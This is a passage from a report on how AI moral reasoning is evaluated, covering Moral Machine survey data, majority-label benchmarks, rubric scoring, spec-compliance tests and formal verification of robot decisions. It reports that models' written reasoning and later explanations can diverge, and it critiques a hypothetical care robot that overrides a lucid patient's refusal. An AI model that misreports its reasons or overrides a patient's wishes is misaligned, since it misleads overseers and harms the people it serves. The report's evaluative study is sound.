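A more modest version of the conclusion doesn't need a metaethical premise. Snoswell and colleagues base it on reasonable pluralism, the condition in which reasonable people hold different moral views on the same question. When the people who label an item disagree, and the tester has no accepted way to show that one side is right, a system earns marks for agreeing with whichever side the key adopted. A realist, a relativist and an error theorist can all accept this. The argument applies only to contested items, but Snoswell and colleagues think most moral problems above a certain level of complexity are contested.

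### Forty million answers about a car

The best-known candidate for a moral answer key came from a website that opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used it to study how the public thinks driverless cars should behave in accidents in which someone will die. Visitors saw two possible outcomes of an accident and clicked on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one example, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

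Each session had 13 accidents, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possible combinations. The accidents varied in nine ways: whether the potential victims were people or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million in the manuscript version of the article. Participants found the site and chose to play, so they were not a random sample. Awad and colleagues suggest that they resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people likely to buy driverless cars first, a group that excludes many of the people those cars might hit.

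The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, which means the young were spared in about three out of four straight choices between the two. Even on this preference, one of the three strongest, about a quarter of decisions favored the old.

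Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for sparing people over pets, and a strong preference for sparing women and the physically fit.

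Some of the differences correlated with social conditions. People in countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to spare high-status characters. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally. These country-level correlations don't show what caused the differences, but they make it hard to regard the averages as a record of moral facts, since a country's inequality may well be part of why its people favor executives over homeless people.

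### From a survey to an answer key

Awad and colleagues mostly present their results as information about public expectations. They compare these results with rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbid a car to choose between victims by personal features such as age. The public's preference for saving children conflicts with this rule, but Awad and colleagues do not conclude that the rule is mistaken. They write that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but should expect to have to explain themselves and to face a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child. They also warn against treating data from a self-selected sample as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

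An answer key built from the same data would mark a car wrong for following the German rule whenever the majority disagreed with that rule. Awad and colleagues lean somewhat toward this use themselves near the end of the article, where they look forward to communities deciding what is right and making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

Three of them had already helped design a system that would do something like it. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine users to build a statistical model of each user's preferences, then merging these into one model of society's preferences. A car would use the merged model only if every technical way of avoiding an accident had failed and the law had not settled what to do. It would then choose the outcome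 that the voters would find least catastrophic.

Critics object that this derives an "ought" from an "is". The fact that most people say a car should spare the young does not by itself mean that it should. The inference becomes valid with a further premise, such as that machines on public roads should do what the public wants when nobody can establish the right answer. Noothigattu and colleagues come close to stating such a premise when they say that society's opinion can serve as an approximation when there are no agreed ethical principles. That is a political claim about who should decide, and the number of responses is not evidence for it.

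Researchers have also used the survey to grade language models. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave accident scenarios to 52 models, calculated each model's preferences on the nine factors, and measured how far those preferences were from the human averages. They accurately describe a short distance as alignment with human preferences and don't claim that it makes a model more ethical.

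The distance is easy to read that way, though. The human averages include preferences of about 0.5 for the young, 0.3 for people of high status, 0.2 for the fit and 0.1 for women. A model that obeyed the German rule would score zero on all four. Even if it matched the public exactly on the other five factors, its distance would be √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.6. A model that copied all the public's preferences, including the one for executives over homeless people, would have a distance of zero and rank higher.

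### Are dilemmas the wrong kind of question?

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) raises a separate objection to this kind of data, about its questions. Philosophers invented the trolley problem to examine people's intuitions, and he argues that using it as a test item is a category mistake.

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 article about abortion, to ask why it can be permissible to do something that one foresees will cause a death. In the version most used today, a bystander rather than the driver decides whether to divert the trolley from five people towards one. In a companion case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person and save five, but most people would divert the trolley and not push the person. Comparing the cases prompts a search for the difference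 that matters, and trolleys make a useful example because, unlike with abortion, few people have strong feelings about them.

In LaCroix's account, a dilemma can only show what explains certain intuitions if you have them, not that diverting the trolley is right. A consistent utilitarian would both divert and push, and so would lose marks under an answer key that read "divert, but do not push", even though no one had shown that utilitarianism is false.

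Nallur, by contrast, argues from an engineer's perspective that dilemmas offer a neutral and objective way to test a machine, whatever theory its builders used. Nallur expects researchers to keep using them until someone proposes another objective test. Anyone can give two machines the same dilemma and compare the results, but the comparison is no longer neutral once someone marks one result as correct.

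LaCroix goes further and claims that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. This doesn't follow from what he says about their purpose, because a case designed to be hard, or to bring out a conflict between two theories, may still have a right answer. He concedes in a footnote that dilemmas could be used to validate machines if someone established that a utilitarian calculation was the correct theory. The difficulty, then, is that nobody knows the answers, or at least nobody can show that they do, and the writer of an answer key must be able to defend its answers.

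LaCroix also considers the anti-realist who says that, without moral facts, survey data is the closest anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour. He accepts this but calls it beside the point, because researchers often believe they are measuring moral facts when they are measuring opinion. His objection is to how researchers describe their results, so a tester who avoids that mistake could still learn from a pair of dilemmas, for example whether a model distinguishes diverting a trolley from pushing someone in front of it, and what reason it gives. Foot used the trolley cases for roughly the same purpose.

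### Delphi

A similar dispute reached the general public in October 2021, when researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put a language model called Delphi on a website. Anyone could type in an act and read a short verdict, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". Jiang and colleagues had trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgements by crowd workers, and human raters accepted up to 92 per cent of its verdicts. Delphi handled some fine distinctions. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save your child was okay, and that killing one to please your child was wrong. But visitors got it to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy.

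Talat and colleagues published a response within weeks and a fuller critique in 2022. Jiang and colleagues had called their approach descriptive because the model learnt what people judge. Talat and colleagues objected that the output did not look like a description. A visitor who asks about an act and reads "it's wrong" receives a moral judgement without learning whose it is. According to Snoswell and colleagues, Talat and colleagues also objected that the crowd workers did not represent the people such a system would affect. They wanted machine ethics to concentrate on present and near-future uses of technology, where somebody can be held accountable.

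LaCroix makes the same point about one of the datasets that went into Delphi. The dataset's makers said it lets models learn "basic ethical understanding", but the metric only measures how closely a model matches the average annotator.

A more representative crowd would address only part of this criticism. Even with a perfect sample of humanity, Jiang and colleagues would have had to reduce many different answers to one verdict per question.

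### What majority labels add

Benchmarks usually take the majority's answer as the correct one. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and people split 60–40 on every one. The average respondent will match the key 60 per cent of the time, and a model that always sides with the majority will score 100 per cent. Someone could conclude that the model has better moral judgement than people do, although it has only learnt which answer is more common. A model that reproduced the split, giving the minority's answer 40 per cent of the time, would score 60 per cent.

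Real models sometimes exaggerate the majority view. In the Moral Machine data, people's preference for sparing humans over pets was about 0.6, meaning they spared the humans in roughly four decisions out of five. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's results, GPT-4's preference was above 0.9, or more than 19 decisions out of 20. GPT-4 would have scored almost full marks on that factor against an answer key based on the majority's choices.

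Very different patterns of disagreement can also produce the average of 60 per cent. If the majority consists of different people each time, everybody may score about 60. If it is always the same 60 people, they score 100 and the other 40 score zero, so the benchmark measures which camp someone belongs to.

Noothigattu and colleagues quote a serious argument for siding with the majority, which is that combining many people's moral views can cancel out individual mistakes and give a better system than any one person could. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, a model that always follows the majority judges better than the average respondent. But the argument requires that there is a right answer and that the minority has missed it by accident. If 40 per cent of nurses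 give more weight to the patient's privacy than the others do, they haven't made the kind of mistake that averaging removes. The tester can't tell from the labels alone whether the minority made accidental mistakes or holds different values.

Researchers who combine the votes also have to decide how much each vote counts. Among the 130 countries in the Moral Machine comparison, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. Pooling all the individuals gives the largest group over 4,000 times the influence of the smallest. Averaging the countries gives every country equal weight, so one respondent in the smallest group counts for as much as 4,000 in the largest. Either method can be defended, and the data don't determine which one to use.

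The voting rule is a similar choice, because different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues partly address this by proving that, for the kinds of statistical model they use, all the common voting rules pick the same option. But the theorem applies to a single model of society's preferences, so someone has already combined the voters' preferences and decided how much a dissenting minority affects the result.

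Turning survey answers into weights can change what a percentage means. In a related project on kidney donation, another team asked 289 crowd workers to compare types of patient and used the answers to set weights for breaking ties. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times out of ten, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

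### When majorities contradict themselves

Majority voting can also produce an answer key that no consistent person could agree with. Suppose three nurses judge whether the home-care robot should ring the patient's daughter after the patient has told it not to. They all agree that the robot should ring if, and only if, the missed doses are dangerous and the patient is too confused for her refusal to count.

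| | Are the missed doses dangerous? | Is she too confused for her refusal to count? | Should the robot ring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse B | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each nurse's answers are consistent. But most nurses say the doses are dangerous, most say the patient is too confused, and most reject the conclusion that follows from these two answers under the rule they all accept.

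If a benchmark used the majority answers to these three questions as its labels, each nurse would score two out of three. A model that reasons consistently from the rule could score at most two, because it would have to contradict itself to match all three labels.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining people's judgements can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of judgements from each person, treats everyone alike and decides every question by the same rule. Snoswell and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to build moral ground truth from a crowd's answers.

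Benchmark builders can avoid the contradiction by choosing between respecting people's reasons and respecting their verdicts. If they take votes only on the two factual-looking questions and derive the conclusion, the robot rings the daughter although two of the three nurses think it shouldn't. If they take a vote only on the conclusion, the robot doesn't ring, but the answer key contains no agreed reason why.

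### What defenders of benchmarks can reply

One reply is that many moral questions are uncontested and a benchmark can keep to those, as ETHICS does. Snoswell and colleagues call moral ground truth unattainable, but they make an exception for extreme cases. The reply is strong because people agree that many of the worst things a home-care robot could do are wrong. If a robot would leave a patient lying on the floor, nobody needs to settle whose values the answer key contains before rejecting it.

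I think filtering items for agreement refutes the claim that a moral benchmark is impossible, at least for tests that look for plain failures. But the filter removes the hard cases, so a high score doesn't show that a system handles them well. Which items pass also depends on who was asked, and for ETHICS that was a crowd of English speakers in three countries. An item about sparing the young might pass in Latin America and fail in East Asia.

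Builders can also declare whose values a benchmark contains. LaCroix and Luccioni make a similar recommendation: they urge researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, because talking about values leads people to ask whose they are. For example, a builder could report that a system agrees with 12 experienced British nurses in 85 per cent of cases. Anyone can check that claim, and it is useful to a hospital that trusts those nurses.

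The score then shows only which system is closer to the named group, not which is more ethical. Naming a group also doesn't show that its values should be followed. LaCroix and Luccioni note that buyers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers, so a manufacturer could honestly declare that its benchmark contains its customers' values and still sell a car that is dangerous to pedestrians. For the home-care robot, someone would have to explain why the key records nurses' views when the patient's privacy is at stake. And since 12 nurses will sometimes disagree, the builders would still have to choose how to combine their answers.

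The most ambitious reply is that disagreement doesn't show that all answers are equally good. People disagree about many questions that have a correct answer, and some moral opinions rest on factual errors, self-interest or inconsistency. A nurse who would ring the daughter because she believes one missed tablet is fatal has a worse case than a colleague who knows it isn't. Majorities have also been badly wrong, as in societies that accepted slavery. Anyone who thinks those societies were mistaken already believes a moral view can be better than the one most people hold.

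This allows for a benchmark that measures more than popularity, and it gives critics a reason to challenge a bad label even when most annotators chose it. But it doesn't justify using majority labels, because a model with better judgement than the majority would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The builders would have to defend each contested answer with an argument that other people could examine. For the patient who doesn't want her daughter to know, they would need to establish how dangerous the missed doses are, how well the patient understands the danger and how much her refusal should count. Informed and careful people may agree on the first two and still disagree about the third.

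## Scoring without a single right answer

If careful nurses disagree about how much a patient's refusal should count, a tester can't mark one verdict as correct. The tester can instead ask people which of two answers is better, check the reasoning against a list of criteria, accept any verdict within a range, or compare the answer with the developer's published rules. All four methods produce a score, but each requires someone to make a moral choice first.

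### Asking people which answer is better

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a version in which the conversation is about morality and the machine passes if the judge can't identify it. A machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than a person would, so they also suggested a comparative version in which the judge says whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

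The Andersons' program GenEth derived principles from cases on which ethicists agreed. To test it, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. This figure measures agreement with those five people on questions the Andersons chose.

Disagreement was a bigger problem for MedEthEx, their earlier program. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that a medical ethicist trained it by rating how each option in a case bore on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and saying which option was right. The program needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it would predict what its trainer would advise, and its score would depend on whether the judges shared the trainer's views.

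Arnold and Scheutz objected to the moral Turing test itself because a machine can imitate a decent person by deceiving the judge or by reasoning badly but convincingly, and because talking well about morality is different from acting well. They preferred to verify a transparent decision process. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, and the exchange continued into 2025.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on GPT-4, without live conversation, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They described ten acts, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and collected short explanations from people and GPT-4 of why each was or wasn't wrong. The human explanations were the best of those written by 68 undergraduates, while GPT-4's were its first answers, limited to 600 characters.

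The final sample of 286 American adults compared the explanations in pairs, without knowing that a computer had written half of them. In ten comparisons on intelligence, the median participant chose GPT-4's explanation three more times than the student's. On trustworthiness and virtue, the margin was one. There was no significant difference on compassion. These results meant that GPT-4 passed the comparative test. The researchers then revealed that one explanation in each pair came from a computer, and the typical participant identified it about seven times out of ten, so GPT-4 failed the original test.

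Students in an introductory philosophy course are a fairly easy comparison. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used a harder one, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They took 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have memorised his replies, and showed it one of his answers as a guide to style. The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students and a small panel of academics and clergy.

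Judges found GPT-4's advice and the columnist's about equally useful when they rated each piece on its own, but they picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time when they had to choose between the two. The figure was 59.6 per cent for the online participants, 55.5 for the experts and 51.3 for the MBA students, and only the online participants' figure was clearly different from an even split. According to Meincke and colleagues, Dillion and colleagues also found in 2025 that people rated GPT-4o's advice above the columnist's.

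None of this shows that the preferred advice was better. Judges may reward fluent, orderly prose. GPT-4's explanations in Aharoni and colleagues' test were also about a quarter longer than the students'. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to that study, makes the objection about style in its title. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that sophisticated language may affect how intelligent a model seems in such tests.

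Judges also react to labels. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6 per cent of participants preferred a human adviser before reading any advice. Among those who read both pieces of advice with the sources named, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's, compared with 46.3 per cent when the sources were hidden. Both groups read the same advice, so the label seems to account for about 7 percentage points of the preference.

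GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, so these margins are weak evidence about current models. The difficulty with the judges applies to any model. Kilov and colleagues compare it to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

### Scoring the reasoning

A tester can make the judges' task more specific by dividing it up. Kilov and colleagues asked six language models and a group of ordinary people to respond to 12 published cases with five things: the morally relevant features of a case, how much each one matters, why it matters, an overall judgement, and any further information that would help. Then 590 judges compared the responses in pairs and said which was better on each of the five.

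The researchers turned these choices into a strength β for each source, with the human responses fixed at zero. In the statistical model they used, the probability that source *i* beats source *j* is

1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 at finding relevant features, so its responses would beat the human ones about 58 per cent of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any task.

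A second experiment used 12 unpublished cases, with morally loaded wording removed and the relevant details left among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β for finding relevant features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means it would win about 41 per cent of comparisons with people. Two other models also did significantly worse than people, and GPT-4o lost its lead. This supports the complaint that written cases usually pick out much of the relevant detail for the model in advance. But the cases were also new to the models, and a different group of judges did the rating, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the irrelevant details.

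The second experiment included answers from professional philosophers, and judges rated them no higher than lay people's answers. Perhaps philosophers are no better at everyday cases. Alternatively, lay judges may not recognise better reasoning, or the researchers may have made the two groups' answers too similar to tell apart by selecting the best of several from each group.

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, rely less on the judges' impressions. They had 53 people with a background in moral philosophy write down in advance what good reasoning about a case should include or avoid. The result was 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion covers one point and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response satisfies a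 positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it. In effect, the score is

100 × (total weight of satisfied criteria) / (total weight of all criteria),

with minus signs ignored.

A language model, GPT-oss-120b, marks whether a response meets each criterion. In its worst category, it scored about 76 out of 100 against experts' labels on a standard measure of accuracy, so a fair number of individual marks will be wrong.

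The criteria are meant to allow for either conclusion. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The arguments for the two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not significant, though 30 cases are too few to rule out a modest bias. Even these arguments scored well below 1, so a middling score isn't necessarily a sign of poor reasoning.

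Models tested in *MoReBench* did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at explaining how conflicting considerations bear on each other. They satisfied roughly 80 per cent of the criteria on harm and 42 to 48 per cent of those on logic, depending on whether one uses the averages in the paper's text or its results table. Larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones from the same company.

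Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute the low scores partly to the criteria. Lazar also co-wrote Kilov's study and the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, which both reach more sceptical conclusions about the models. He and Zhu had newer models write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89 per cent of the content of the human ones, while its ordinary answers to the same cases scored 71 per cent. The model could evidently identify considerations that it left out of its answers, which is encouraging for developers but doesn't help a patient who relies on those answers.

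They also argue that many criteria break *MoReBench*'s instruction to cover only what most good responses would include. After they had 44 per cent of the criteria rewritten to be more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of that rise was inevitable, because looser criteria are easier to meet. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both models were also scored. Under the new criteria, GPT-5.4 scored 89.9 and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have the necessary moral knowledge. It could also mean that the new criteria no longer separate good reasoning from mediocre reasoning.

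The criteria and their weights now reflect the disputed values. More than half of the 53 experts were from the United States and another 17 per cent from Britain. A second expert reviewed every list of criteria, which helps catch one person's oddities but is less likely to catch assumptions both experts share.

### Reasons given and reasons used

A response can satisfy every criterion and still misreport how the model reached its verdict. *MoReBench* tries to get closer to that process by grading "thinking traces", the text a reasoning model produces before its final answer. For most commercial models, however, outsiders see only a generated summary of this text. Across the models tested, scores for traces and final answers were weakly correlated (0.21), or moderately correlated (0.47) after a correction for length.

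MINT Lab describes a study by Samway and colleagues that gave 640 trolley problems to more than 50 models. The reasoning that models wrote before answering relied more on duties, while the explanations they gave afterwards relied more on consequences. This difference suggests that at least one of the two is not a complete account of how the models reached their verdicts.

A tester can check a stated reason with the swaps that Haas and colleagues propose. If the home-care robot says it rang the daughter because missing the tablets was dangerous, but still rings her when the missed tablets are harmless vitamins, the danger was not the deciding reason.

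### Accepting a range of verdicts

Snoswell and colleagues suggest judging a model by whether it is reasonable, the standard that people in a diverse society apply to each other. In their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. They borrow from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people who can't establish the moral truth should aim to cooperate. Others can cooperate with a reasonable agent, even when they would have chosen differently, because they can predict how it will respond to moral reasons.

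A panel decides in advance which range of verdicts is acceptable for each case, and the system's score is the percentage of its verdicts that fall within that range. Almost any verdict passes if the range is very wide, while a very narrow range amounts to an answer key. One survey of 69 papers counts ten that assess whether verdicts are reasonable in this sense, yet it also describes this part of its account as "still untouched". This may mean that nobody has worked out how to set the range. A panel of nurses might choose a different range from a panel of patients, and deciding by vote would bring back the problems with majorities.

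Evaluators can score consistency without deciding which verdict is right. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* treats consistency as a minimum requirement for a moral adviser. The results in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* show why it isn't enough to check that each answer falls within an acceptable range. Asked 1,000 times whether to divert the trolley, GPT-4o said yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. Many philosophers would accept any of these responses, but two people who asked the same question would have only about a one-in-three chance of getting the same kind of response. OpenAI's o1-mini was far more consistent, saying yes 99.2 per cent of the time.

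A model may be consistently wrong, and two consistent models may disagree. In a study of everyday conflicts from Reddit that MINT Lab summarises, GPT-4 and Claude agreed with their own earlier verdicts at 0.85 and 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between different models never exceeded 0.34. To test consistency across similar cases, evaluators must also decide which cases are morally similar. Someone who thinks family members have a special claim to know will not treat ringing a daughter and ringing a neighbour as the same case.

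Steerability is how far a system can be directed, at the time of use, to reason from a given moral outlook. It matters most when a wide range of answers is acceptable, because the people a system works for can then choose among them. Thirteen papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested steerability, each in a different way.

*MoReBench* has a separate set of 150 scenarios in which the model is told which of five moral theories to use and is scored on criteria that experts wrote from within that theory. Models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8 on Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 58.0 on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 on Gauthier's contractarianism, which treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people. Scores on virtue ethics ranged from 27.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74.7 for a Qwen3 model. A clinic that wants a robot to reason from a less common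 moral outlook should therefore check whether it can do so.

A system that anyone can steer in any direction is dangerous, so Snoswell and colleagues want steering to stay within commonsense bounds. Someone must also set those bounds and decide whether the patient, her daughter or the clinic gets to steer the system.

### Checking a model against its maker's rules

Some developers publish a document about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A tester can break such a document into separate statements, write prompts that test each one, and have a person or another model judge whether each response complies. The score is the share of responses that comply.

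*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules. It used each developer's models as judges, because a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's own model is the judge. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent.

A low compliance score sometimes reflects a flaw in the document a model is judged against. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflict and gave them to 12 models. The models' responses differed widely in more than 70,000 scenarios, and this disagreement often pointed to principles that contradicted each other or could be read in two ways. In such cases, the judge has to decide what the document requires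 before scoring any responses.

Scoring a model on conformity to written rules has one clear advantage over using a crowd's labels, which is that anyone can read the rules, criticise them and know roughly what to expect. But a model could get a perfect score by obeying a company's rule to always side with the paying customer, and two models could both score 100 per cent on documents that require opposite things. A high score shows only that the model carries out its developer's moral choices.

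### One case under all four methods

Suppose a patient with a heart condition has refused her tablet two mornings in a row. She is lucid and has told her home-care robot not to ring her daughter. Version A of the robot's software warns her briefly that missing more doses could make her ill, asks why she doesn't want the tablet and agrees not to ring. Version B gives a warm, well-organised speech about her health, her privacy and her daughter's concern, argues that the danger outweighs her wishes, and then rings the daughter.

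Suppose an expert writes a rubric with five criteria: mentions the danger (+3), recognises her wish for privacy (+3), explains how the two weigh against each other (+3), asks why she refused (+2), and deceives or threatens her (−3). Version A misses only the explanation, so it gets 11 of 14 points, while Version B misses only the question and gets 12. The other results in the table are also invented.

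| Method | Version A | Version B | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people choose the better response | 43 votes | 57 votes | Matching the two for length and tone |
| Rubric | 79% | 86% | Raising the weight of "asks why" to 3, which gives both 80% |
| Range set by a panel of nurses | Inside | Outside | A panel that accepts contact with family after two missed doses |
| Maker's rule: ring the family contact after two missed doses | Breaks it | Complies | A rule against sharing health information when a lucid patient objects |

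Version B wins on three of the four methods, even though it rings after the patient asked it not to. It earns credit for recognising her wish, but the rubric has no criterion for respecting it. An expert who thought a lucid patient's refusal should be decisive would have added a criterion with a weight of −3 for ringing anyway, and version A would have won by 14 points to 12 out of 17.

The tester could also run the case again with small changes. A clinic could tell both versions to put the patient's own wishes first and see whether version B stops ringing the daughter. Replacing the daughter with a son would test consistency. If version B rang daughters but not sons, nurses who disagree about privacy could still agree that it had a fault.

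## How a proof of ethical behaviour is made

Benchmarks, human judges and rubrics all depend on the cases somebody chose, so they can miss a fault that appears only in a combination nobody tried. A tester who never tries a patient with a son, for example, will not find out that version B rings only daughters. Formal verification uses mathematical argument to cover all the combinations at once. Engineers were using it on computer chips and communication protocols long before anyone tried it on ethics. Much of the work on ethical machines comes from Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Manchester, and their co-workers.

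### A model, a property and a search

An engineer starts with a model, M, which describes the states a system can be in and the steps between them. A run is one path through those states. The engineer then writes a property, φ, which is a logical statement that is true or false of each run. The claim M ⊨ φ (read "M satisfies φ") means that φ is true of every run of M.

Suppose the home-care robot's patient should take a tablet every morning and every evening. The robot counts missed doses. It sets the count back to zero when she takes a tablet, and alerts the nurse when the count reaches two. A programmer who wanted separate records for each day has also made it reset the count at midnight. The property is the one from the start: whenever the patient misses two doses in a row, the robot eventually alerts the nurse. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of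 states, it looks like this:

□(two_missed → ◇alert)

The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually".

At each dose the patient either takes the tablet or doesn't, so the program that searches the runs (the model checker) follows one branch, then backs up and follows the other. A week has 14 doses and therefore 16,384 possible patterns, and the robot may run for years. But if the checker records the time of day, the count, whether the patient missed her last dose and whether the robot has sent an alert, there are at most 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. When a branch returns to a state the checker has already examined, nothing new can follow, so the checker can stop there and a finite search can cover runs of any length.

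In this case the search fails, and the checker prints the run that broke the property, which engineers call a counterexample:

1. The patient misses her evening tablet, and the count goes to 1.
2. Midnight comes, and the count goes back to 0.
3. She misses her morning tablet, and the count goes to 1.
4. She takes every tablet from then on, and the robot never alerts the nurse.

A tester who had the patient miss a morning and an evening tablet on the same day would have seen the alert arrive and not found the error. The counterexample shows the programmer which line to remove, and the checker can then run again.

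Theorem proving is an alternative to model checking. An engineer derives φ step by step from a logical description of the system. This method can handle systems with infinitely many states but often needs an expert to guide it. The model of the system can also take other forms. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025), for example, uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as events happen.

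A robot's cameras, motors and surroundings are too complicated for a search of this kind, so Dennis and her co-workers check only the part of the program that makes decisions, giving it every combination of inputs it could receive. They usually write this part as a "beliefs, desires, intentions" agent, a program made of beliefs (stored information that may be false), goals and rules for acting on them. Dennis's slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* use an agent with two rules: stop if you believe there is an obstacle, and follow a path if you believe there is one. The four possible inputs are an obstacle, a path, both and neither. The property to check is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. Many agent languages apply the first rule that fits, so if the programmer had listed the path rule first, the input with both an obstacle and a path would produce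 a counterexample.

The property covers only what the agent believes and tries to do. A robot with a dirty camera could satisfy it and still drive into a chair. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues accept this limit in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, a paper on a robot governed by Asimov's laws. They write that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but that it is possible to show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". That is close to what this report calls moral competence, as long as the reasons written into the program are good.

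### What is there to prove?

To use "the system always does the right thing" as φ, an engineer would have to define the right thing in logic for every case, including those on which people disagree. A model checker cannot help with that. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, say that writing such a definition can be difficult or even impossible. They identify two kinds of property from their earlier projects that an engineer can write down.

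A program has the right *implementation properties* if it applies its ethical theory correctly. Proving this often means showing that the program always picks the option its theory ranks as least bad. An early example is *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, about a robot that tries to keep a person from falling into a hole. They proved that if the robot selects an action and predicts that the person will still fall in, it has predicted the same for all its other actions. The property does not require the robot to save the person, which may be impossible.

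*Scenario properties* are requirements that the program do what it should in a particular kind of situation. They test the theory and the rules, because a program that faithfully follows a bad rule will fail them. As with a benchmark item, somebody has to decide what the program should do, but the checker tries the situation with every variation in the model. In her slides, Dennis adds what she calls sanity checks, such as whether safety overrides everything else and whether the system stays within the law.

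Dennis and Fisher compare the two kinds to verification and validation. The same software can check both, and a system may pass one and fail the other.

### Asimov's laws, 27 ways

Asimov's three laws say, roughly, that a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Bremner and colleagues chose them for convenience rather than because they are good ethics. The laws are well known, simple and ranked, which makes them suitable for showing that a proof is possible.

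Their robot shares a small arena with a second robot that stands in for a human and may walk towards a dangerous object. The ethical robot simulates several tasks, meaning places it could walk to, and predicts how each would turn out. The program turns each law into a distance:

| Law | What the robot compares |
|---|---|
| First | How far the human stays from danger |
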